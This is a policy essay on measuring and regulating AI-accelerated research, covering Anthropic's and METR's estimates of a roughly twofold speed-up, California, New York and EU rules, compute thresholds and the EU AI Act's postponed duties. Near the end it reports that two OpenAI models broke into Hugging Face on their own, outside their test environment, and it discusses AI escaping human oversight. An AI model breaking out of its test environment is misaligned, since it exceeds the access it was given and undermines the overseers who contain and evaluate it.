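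In its August risk report, Anthropic told the public that AI had sped up its research, but "not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a less certain private version, in which Anthropic put its central estimate just below two and said the true figure might plausibly be above two. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators. The difference between 1.97 and 2 is far inside the margin of error, yet it determined which side of the threshold Anthropic reported. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models of mid-July was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold.

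METR had also criticized Anthropic's February report in a May 2026 review. It argued that the report's staff survey provided little evidence about risk, that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no", and that the report had overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research without fully automating it.

In early November, Anthropic told investors in a securities filing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On 10 November it amended the filing to say that it had met it. Anthropic based this on its overall rate of progress and its expectations for future models, not on what it had observed from current ones. American law punishes companies that mislead investors, so the filing may have given Anthropic a reason to be candid that its own safety policy did not.

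The public steps that followed were mainly disclosures. At the end of November, Mowshowitz called on Anthropic to publish its pretraining loss, as OpenAI had done. Anthropic's chief science officer published it on 4 December. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) wrote that developers must avoid recursive self-improvement without human oversight, and discussed how they might agree on limits. However, Anthropic's threshold does not bind its competitors, and the company can rewrite it.

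### What laws and agreements require

Four sets of rules bear on models that a company uses for its own research.

| Rule | Whom it covers | Internal use | Speed of research |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU code of practice for general-purpose AI models | Signatories, with the strictest part for the most capable models | Risk assessment throughout a model's life, including before release | Asks for estimates of when a new tier of risk will be reached |
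| California's SB 53 | Frontier developers, with the main duties for those with revenue above $500 million | Published framework and regular summaries to the state | No measurement required |
| New York's RAISE Act | Large frontier developers, from January 2027 | Duties modelled largely on California's | No measurement required |
| White House accord | Six companies, voluntarily | Internal safety teams, outside auditors and standards for internal controls | No announced measure |

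The EU code is a voluntary way for companies to show that they comply with the AI Act. Its safety chapter covers models that the Act classes as carrying systemic risk, which the Act presumes for models trained with more than a certain amount of compute. The chapter lists the ability to automate AI research among the capabilities that developers should consider when identifying these risks, and it says they must always assess the risk of losing human control. Developers also have to estimate when they will first have a model above the highest risk tier they have reached so far. This comes close to forecasting the speed of research, so a company that kept moving its estimated dates earlier would give the AI Office useful information about that speed.

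The AI Act itself is weaker on models that stay inside the company, because its duties mainly concern models on the market. Recital 97 excludes a model that a provider uses purely for internal processes, if those processes are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. A regulator could argue that a model that writes the code for the next product is essential to it. No court has ruled on this, and the model could be several generations old by the time one does.

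California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a framework that covers catastrophic risk from internal use of their own models, including the risk that a model gets around human oversight. They must also send summaries of their assessments of that risk to the state's Office of Emergency Services every three months, unless they set another reasonable schedule. However, the law counts a risk as catastrophic only if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. A gradual acceleration of AI research that leaves less time to respond does not meet that definition unless it makes such an incident more likely.

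SB 53 may matter more for the thresholds that companies set themselves. A large developer can face a penalty of up to $1 million each time it violates its own published framework, and it must explain any material change to the framework within 30 days. This gives voluntary triggers some legal force. The law may also discourage precise triggers, because vague ones are harder to violate. Each penalty is at most 0.2 percent of annual revenue, even for the smallest company subject to the law's main duties.

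New York's RAISE Act largely follows California's law, but gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident, where California normally allows 15 days. It also creates an office within the state's financial regulator to oversee developers. Incident reports are better suited to a dangerous act by a model than to a rise in the pace of research, which doesn't happen on a particular date.

Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed the White House accord with President Trump on 29 September 2026. Reuters reported on 3 December that the companies had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the month. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027. The accord could lead to a way of measuring research speed if the companies wanted one. According to Mowshowitz, OpenAI's Sam Altman suggested that discussing pretraining loss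 would further the accord's aims.

### Reporting the speed-up

To track research speed, a government would first need a definition that every company interprets the same way. *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025), a pilot study involving METR, defined a threefold acceleration by the growth of effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by software efficiency, but some participants seem to have understood it differently. The definition is easy to misread. If effective compute normally grows tenfold a year, a threefold acceleration means it grows a thousandfold a year, not thirtyfold, because three years of growth happen in one.

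Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes three public measures: how much AI research is done by AI, how well people oversee AI agents, and how the company divides its compute. The last two would help a regulator judge whether safety work keeps up with research. But a published figure is much less useful if no outsider can check it. Bot Mutiny reports that partway through METR's assessment, Anthropic called off a review of how much compute went to safety work and how much to capabilities, before METR had formed a view on the question.

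Outside evaluators can do some of that checking. METR's progress report of June 2026 argues for assessing a whole company at regular intervals, instead of one model at its release. This suits a process that mostly happens between releases. Anthropic plans to give evaluators from several organisations access similar to that of its own risk teams. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* suggests that a third party should also run the employee surveys, since a company may frame the questions in its own favour.

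An evaluator that depends on a company's consent is in a weak position. Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. It said it wanted to withhold information that could speed up other developers. This concern is serious, because a detailed account of how a company doubled its pace would help competitors do the same. METR acknowledged that it could lose future access if it criticised redactions. One member of its team received a job offer from Anthropic during the period and declined it, and METR had a colleague without that conflict review the member's work.

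Legal powers would solve part of the problem. Mowshowitz supports the journalist Kelsey Piper's proposal that Congress subpoena the full evidence. A routine reporting duty would be less dramatic and would produce comparable figures every few months. California could ask for an estimate of research speed in the summaries it already receives, which its public records law keeps confidential, and publish only a range, such as "between 1.5 and 2".

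Government secrecy also causes problems. In September 2026, a group of advocacy organisations asked President Trump to publish the voluntary framework under which federal agencies review frontier AI systems. Their *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) objects to a confidential process that gives the government priority access to these systems. Publishing the rules and the method, but not each company's numbers, would meet much of this objection.

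A company could also game the figures by choosing an unusually fast period as its baseline, no longer updating a benchmark on which its scores had levelled off, or keeping its best model out of the comparison. Fixing the baseline in advance and requiring companies to include internal models would prevent the simplest tricks. An outside evaluator could also set new, unpublished tasks each year, though it would have to give the old and new tests to the same models to make the scores comparable.

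### Limits on the pace

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed going further. As Kaplan describes the idea, developers would adopt common limits based on loss and other measurements, and each would promise not to cross a limit until its ability to understand and monitor AI had reached a set milestone. Loss is useful for this because developers already measure it and can use it to forecast how strong a model will be.

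The main weakness of a limit on loss is that it can miss large differences in capability. It would have treated GPT-4o and o3 as equals, despite a difference of 22 points in capability. Lorica reports Anthropic's concern that developers would put more effort into reinforcement learning, which has its own alignment problems. Developers could also use the waiting time to find better ways to train, then jump ahead when the limit rose. Adding a capability index would partly address this weakness, but it would bring back the problem of saturated tests. Loss figures from companies with different tokenizers and test texts are not comparable, so each company would need its own limit, or an outside body would have to test all of them on the same text.

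Tadepalli's analysis points to a limit on research compute instead. Compute would be easier to check than the quality of ideas, because chips are expensive and use a lot of electricity. In Tadepalli's formula, halving research compute reduces software progress by about 27 percent. But with research compute frozen, a tenfold increase in AI labour would still make progress about 3.5 times as fast. A compute limit would therefore slow the loop without stopping it. Its effect would weaken as AI learned to get more from each experiment, which TasteVal suggests is happening. The limit would also restrict safety research unless the rules exempted it, and an exemption would give companies a reason to relabel other experiments as safety research.

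Competition makes it hard for one company to adopt any limit alone. A developer that waits for better monitoring may lose customers to one that does not, and states similarly worry about losing ground to each other. An agreement among the leading developers would reduce this pressure, but competition law generally forbids rivals from agreeing to hold back their products. A government could set the limit itself or grant an exemption. It would also have to make sure the limit did not protect the leading companies, as it might if newcomers had to meet the same monitoring milestones before they had any revenue.

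## When to act: thresholds, review dates and postponement in the EU AI Act

A company can rewrite its own threshold for AI-accelerated research whenever it likes, but a legislature may need years to change a law. If lawmakers act too early, they may regulate the wrong thing. If they wait, firms and users may already depend on the products a rule would have changed by the time it is passed.

The EU AI Act addresses the question of when to act in several ways, including scheduled reviews and a compute threshold that the European Commission can change. In July 2026 the EU also postponed the Act's duties for high-risk systems. The delay gives companies time to get proper technical standards, but systems that reach the market before the duties apply may remain exempt for many years.

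### Collingridge's dilemma

The British scholar David Collingridge described the timing problem in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is new, governments can change it easily but know little about its effects. By the time the effects are clear, people have built so much around the technology that changing it is slow and expensive.

Suppose a rule costs 10 and prevents a harm of 100, but there is only a 20 percent chance that the harm is real. Acting now costs 10, and never acting costs 20 on average. A government can also wait until it knows whether the harm is real, and pay for the rule only if it is. By then, however, there is a probability *q* that the rule comes too late to work. Waiting costs on average

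$$0.2\,[\,100q+10(1-q)\,]=2+18q,$$

so it is better than acting now only if *q* is below about 44 percent.

Rules can also be hard to undo. Suppose a rule against an imaginary harm costs another 5 because firms and courts have built on it. Acting now then costs 14 on average, and waiting is better for any *q* up to 67 percent. If the government can instead repeal the unnecessary rule and save half its cost, acting now costs only 6, and waiting is better only if *q* is below 22 percent. A government that does not know *q* can make early action safer by keeping its rule easy to repeal. Collingridge similarly recommended decisions that people can easily correct.

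The example assumes that we will learn the truth by waiting, but that happens only if somebody collects the evidence. After several years of yearly assessments under the Digital Services Act, nobody can say how using an algorithmic feed for a decade affects people.

### Acting early against a growing harm

Kolt and colleagues argue that delay does the most damage when a harm multiplies. They compare AI to an epidemic, in which closing a border helps before the infection has spread but may do little afterwards, even though officials know much more by then. In such cases, the burdens of acting early often just add up rather than multiply.

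Suppose a harm costs 1 in its first year. A rule costs 5 a year and holds the harm at its level in the year the rule starts. The table shows the combined cost of the harm and the rule over ten years.

| Rule starts in | Harm doubles every year | Harm grows by 1 every year |
|---|---|---|
| Year 1 | 60 | 60 |
| Year 4 | 98 | 69 |
| Year 7 | 339 | 69 |
| Never | 1,023 | 55 |

A regulator cannot tell from the first two years of figures whether a harm is doubling each year or growing by the same amount each year, because in both cases it is 1 in the first year and 2 in the second. A six-year delay is ruinous if the harm is doubling, but never acting leads to the smallest total loss if it is growing steadily.

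Kolt and colleagues conclude that regulators may have to act on incomplete evidence, for instance by tightening a safety standard when interim tests reveal a dangerous capability. They treat close connections between an AI system and other systems as a warning that harm could spread and multiply. Such connections are a useful clue, but they do not prove that effects compound. For example, the American lead in chips has not clearly widened the country's lead in models.

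### Could people lose control gradually?

Some researchers think the harm could be permanent, which would make *q* high. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that economies and governments serve people partly because they need people's work and taxes. A government that depends on workers' taxes has reason to keep workers healthy and educated. If AI did most of the work and the taxes came from the companies that owned it, that reason would weaken. The companies could also spend some of their profits to get more favorable laws, which would further increase their share of the economy. This could happen even if every AI system did exactly what its owner wanted.

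Atoosa Kasirzadeh, in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2025), contrasts a single decisive catastrophe with an accumulation of smaller harms, such as manipulation, surveillance and economic disruption. Together, these harms could weaken institutions until they collapse under a shock they would once have survived. A law that counts only large single incidents as catastrophic, as California's does, would not cover this build-up.

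In *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), the philosopher William MacAskill asks how long a bad outcome could last. Dictatorships often change course when the dictator dies and a successor takes over. A regime might avoid such changes for a very long time by putting an advanced AI system in charge of enforcing its constitution, because the system could be copied exactly onto new hardware repeatedly.

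These are mostly arguments about how a loss of control could happen, with little data to support them. Countries that depend on oil revenue offer a partial test of the first argument, since their governments also depend less on taxing workers. Many are authoritarian, but Norway was a stable democracy before it found oil and still is one. This suggests that disempowerment is not inevitable, and it gives some support to acting early, because Norway's institutions were in place before the oil money arrived.

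### Waiting and building resilience

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect governments to have more time. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they distinguish advances in AI methods from organisations' adoption of AI. They think adoption will take decades because people have to change how they work. Factories gained little from electric motors until owners redesigned whole buildings and production lines around them, about forty years after the first power stations.

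They recommend resilience, society's ability to absorb harm and recover from it. Better cyber defences are useful whether AI advances quickly or slowly. Restricting powerful AI to a few licensed companies would do damage if the fears behind it were mistaken, and it would leave everyone exposed to failures at those companies.

Early privacy regulation shows how a rule can have unintended costs. *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janssen, Kesler and colleagues, 2022) found that about a third of the apps in Google's store left after the EU's General Data Protection Regulation took effect, and that new app launches fell by half. People may have been better off without some of the lost apps. *Privacy and Market Concentration* (Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg, 2023) found that websites dropped smaller technology vendors first, which raised concentration among vendors by 17 percent.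 Most of that increase had faded by the end of 2018, but it lasted in advertising.

AI adoption probably varies too much in speed for there to be one answer about when to regulate. Over a billion people used AI within about three years, which is faster than the electricity comparison would suggest. But asking a chatbot to improve an email changes much less than rebuilding a hospital around AI. An employer can start screening job applicants with rented software within a week, so the case for early rules is stronger for hiring software than for uses that take years to build. Both camps want governments to gather more evidence now, which costs little if the harm never comes.

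### A compute threshold that ages in two directions

The AI Act's strictest duties for general-purpose models apply to those with systemic risk, as the Act defines it. Under *Article 51*, a model is presumed to have the "high impact capabilities" needed for this classification if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP. A developer can try to rebut the presumption. The European Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, on its own initiative or after an alert from the Act's scientific panel.

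An Nvidia H100 performs about 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second at its peak. If a training run achieves 40 percent of that, it reaches the threshold after about 7 million GPU-hours, or a month on 10,000 chips. Sarvam's 18 million GPU-hours from the Indian government would be enough for two and a half such runs.

Developers know roughly how much compute a training run will take before they start it, so they can prepare for the duties. But the compute threshold goes out of date quickly. According to figures that Kolt and colleagues cite, training compute grew four- to fivefold a year between 2010 and 2024. At 4.5-fold growth, a developer whose largest run is a tenth of the threshold would cross it in about a year and a half. Better methods also let developers reach the same capability with less compute.

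If these methods cut the compute needed for a given capability by two thirds each year, the threshold would have to fall to about 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP after two years to keep covering models as capable as those it covered at first. It would have to rise to about 2 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP, about 180 times the first figure, to keep covering only the leading developers.

Article 51 directs the Commission to update the threshold when necessary to "reflect the state of the art". The Act also defines high-impact capabilities by comparison with the most advanced models, which favours raising the threshold. Raising it would focus the Commission's limited staff on the strongest models, but a model that can help somebody make a weapon is no safer after a competitor releases a better one.

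The Center for Data Innovation's *AI’s Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* points to further gaps. In distillation, a developer trains a small model on a large one's answers, which gives it much of the large model's ability for a fraction of the compute. Reasoning models also do much of their computation after training. A developer could keep a model's training compute just under the threshold and then run it a hundred times longer on every question, and none of that extra compute would count towards the threshold.

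The think tank wants a definition based on capabilities, but capability tests soon become saturated. A reasonable compromise would be to use a low compute threshold to decide which models need testing, and the test results to decide which face the strictest duties.

The Commission can change the threshold by a delegated act, a kind of secondary law. The European Parliament and the EU's member governments have three months to object and can extend that period by another three. That is fast for legislation, but the threshold was still 10<sup>25</sup> in the text in force at the end of July 2026.

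### Why the EU postponed its high-risk rules

The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) delayed the Act's duties for stand-alone high-risk systems, such as software for hiring or credit decisions, by sixteen months, from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. It delayed the duties for high-risk AI inside regulated products, such as medical devices, by twelve months, from August 2027 to 2 August 2028.

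Its preamble gives two main reasons. The technical standards that explain how to comply were late, and the national authorities that should enforce the rules were not in place on time. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026) reports, citing a European Parliament briefing, that only eight member states had told the Commission about their national contact points by March 2026, seven months after the deadline. Without standards, a company would have had to guess what "appropriate" accuracy or oversight meant, and might have had to rebuild its compliance system once the standards were published.

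The change was also part of a wider package to reduce regulation, which the Commission presented as saving €5 billion by 2029 (Rijo, 2026, *Explaining Digital Omnibus*). Banks welcomed the delay (Clancy, 2026, *EU banks welcome high-risk systems breather from delay in AI act*), but others in industry complained that deregulation was too slow, and digital-rights groups that it went too far (Stan, 2026, *Europe's red-tape bonfire has pleased almost no one*). The legal scholar Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, considers the Act's demands on high-risk systems excessive and argues that the changes, which she calls mostly cosmetic, delay the rules without fixing them.

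The Omnibus also shows that the EU can act quickly against a visible harm. Lawmakers used it to ban AI systems that produce sexual images of people without their consent, and the ban took effect on 2 December 2026, about a year after the Commission proposed the package. A harm that grows a little each year is unlikely to attract the same attention.

### Reviews without much to review

The postponement moved the duties but left the Act's main review dates alone. The European Commission's *Article 112* sets out most of the calendar.

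| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| Every year | The Commission checks the lists of high-risk uses and banned practices |
| 2 December 2027 | Duties begin for stand-alone high-risk systems |
| 2 August 2028 | Duties begin for high-risk AI in regulated products |
| 2 August 2028 | First reports due on the high-risk categories, supervision and the AI Office |
| 2 August 2029 | First general evaluation due |
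| 2 August 2031 | Assessment of enforcement due |

The first reports in August 2028 are meant to examine, among other things, the fines member states have imposed and how many companies have entered the market since the Act applied. The duties for stand-alone systems will have applied for only eight months by then, and those for products will begin the day the reports are due, so the Commission will have hardly any experience to report. The general evaluation a year later will be more useful, although harms that build up over several years may still be hard to see.

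Kolt and colleagues observe that nobody has specified what evidence would lead the EU to add a use to the high-risk list or remove one. They do not consider this a serious defect, because a detailed list of conditions would probably leave out whatever happens next. The weakness is that the Commission can complete each yearly check without changing anything or having to explain what evidence would have led it to make a change. It could publish a few indicators in advance, such as how many people a type of system affects and how often they complain, without committing itself to a particular response.

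### What may become settled by 2028

The delay matters most for systems that companies sell before the new dates. Under the amended Article 111, the high-risk duties apply to these systems only if their design changes significantly afterwards. The exemption covers a whole type and model, so if a vendor sells one copy of its hiring software in November 2027, it can keep selling identical copies for years. Only systems intended for public authorities have a final deadline, in August 2030.

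Suppose vendors release 300 new high-risk systems a year. A sixteen-month delay then exempts 400 more. If vendors redesign or withdraw a tenth of those still exempt each year, about 236 will remain exempt after five years. By then, switching costs will make it harder for a compliant competitor to win these vendors' customers.

The exemption may also discourage improvements, because a vendor takes on all the duties if it thoroughly redesigns a biased system but not if it leaves the system alone. It is unclear whether retraining a model on new data counts as a significant change. The exemption does protect users such as hospitals, which might otherwise have to stop using equipment that they bought lawfully and that works well. The EU could keep that protection and still give private users a final deadline, as it did for public authorities.

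One postponement can also make another more likely. Companies that prepared for August 2026 spent money that slower competitors saved. If firms now expect the date to move again, fewer will be ready in December 2027, and their lack of preparation will become an argument for another delay.

### Sunset clauses, triggers and expert bodies

A sunset clause ends a rule on a fixed date unless lawmakers renew it. The Act's rules, by contrast, stay in force even if a review leads to no change. American experience suggests that sunset clauses often fail to end programmes that people have come to rely on. In 2002 Congress created a three-year federal backstop for terrorism insurance. It has since renewed the programme four times, most recently until the end of 2027. The programme lapsed for almost two weeks in January 2015 because Congress missed the renewal deadline.

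A sunset clause on safety duties would let a minority remove them by blocking renewal. Such a clause would suit the compute threshold better. The number could expire every two years unless the Commission confirmed or replaced it and published its reasons. If the Commission was late, the previous number could stay in force for a few months.

Automatic triggers take effect without a new vote. Since 2019, a reserve in the EU's carbon market has withdrawn emission allowances from auction whenever the surplus exceeds 833 million. It releases some when the surplus falls below 400 million. This works fairly well because an official registry counts every allowance. No comparable registry exists for AI capabilities, or even for compute.

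Banking shows the risk of relying on triggers that rest on weaker measurements. International rules suggest that banks should build up extra capital when the ratio of lending to GDP rises more than two percentage points above its long-run trend. In Britain, the boom before 2008 had pushed the trend so high that the ratio stayed below it for years. The Bank of England used its own judgement to raise the requirement to 1 percent. Because it had not followed the indicator mechanically, it was able to cut the requirement to zero when the pandemic began in March 2020, so that banks could keep lending.

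The Commission also proposed a trigger in the Omnibus, under which the high-risk duties would begin six or twelve months after it confirmed that standards and other support were ready, and no later than the dates now in the final law. Lawmakers kept only the fixed dates. This gives companies more certainty and removes a reason for industry to delay the standards it helps write. But companies will have to comply from those dates even if the standards are late again, unless lawmakers grant another delay.

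A standing expert body can notice changes that a fixed indicator misses. Britain's Climate Change Committee recommends limits on emissions and reports on progress every year, and the government must reply to Parliament. Governments have generally adopted the recommended limits, but the committee has often found their policies too weak to meet them. Expert findings can become law faster under the ozone treaty of 1987. Expert panels regularly assess the science, and governments can tighten the schedule for a listed chemical without ratifying a new treaty. Within three years, governments had replaced a planned 50 percent cut in the main ozone-destroying chemicals with a complete phase-out. It helped that few companies made these chemicals and that substitutes were becoming available.

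The AI Act has the beginnings of a system for deciding when to act. Uuk (2026) reports in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* that in November the AI Office briefed the Act's advisory forum on new capabilities, incidents and AI R&D automation. The scientific panel can send the Commission a formal alert about a model, but the Commission decides whether to act on it. Requiring the Commission to publish a reply within, say, two months would make an alert harder to ignore.

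Experts also need information and staff. In August 2026 the Commission gained powers to demand documents from developers of general-purpose models, evaluate the models and impose fines. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reports that its evaluation unit had 36 people. A month earlier, OpenAI had confirmed that two of its models had broken into Hugging Face on their own, outside their test environment. Brando Benifei, a member of the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of this from a company blog post. In November the Commission was still asking OpenAI and Anthropic for details of recent incidents. An open letter that Uuk describes urges the EU to verify developers' statements itself, including how much compute they use. Unless it can do this, the Commission cannot be sure which developers have crossed its compute threshold.

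### Regulatory debt

Programmers use the term "technical debt" for shortcuts that let them finish software on time but make every later change harder. Ramzanali and Lenhart (2026) apply the idea to American technology policy in *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt*. They argue that regulatory debt builds up when a government relies on laws written for other purposes instead of passing suitable new ones. In June 2026, for example, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic suspend access to its newest models, then lifted the restriction within weeks after informal talks, without setting a general rule for future dangerous models.

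Ramzanali and Lenhart want Congress to create an expert agency with its own laws on safety testing, competition and data protection. They are sceptical of proposals to copy FINRA, the private body that supervises American stockbrokers. FINRA works only because it enforces nearly a century of securities law and a government agency oversees it. AI has no comparable body of law or government overseer.

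There is a good case for new laws where old ones do not fit, but new laws can also become harder to change over time. The EU amended its AI Act before the Act's main duties had begun. Machinery now follows a separate route from medical devices, and two similar software products can face different duties because one went on sale a month earlier. Each exception had a reason, but together they make the next amendment harder to write. Companies also adapt to the Act's categories. Paz (2025), in *From Linear Risk to Emergent Harm*, argues that they may split up or relabel systems to avoid a high-risk classification without making them safer, but does not measure how often this happens.

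The American compute threshold shows how a provisional number can outlast the order that introduced it. President Biden's 2023 executive order used 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP, which no model on the market had then reached. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but by then the number had become a reference point. California, New York and Illinois have since put it into law, and a draft federal bill uses it as well. The Center for Data Innovation finds no strong technical basis for it and cites an Epoch AI projection that more than 200 notable models will exceed it by 2030. A shared number saves companies from following a different definition in every state, which also gives each state little incentive to change it alone, even if a better measure becomes available.
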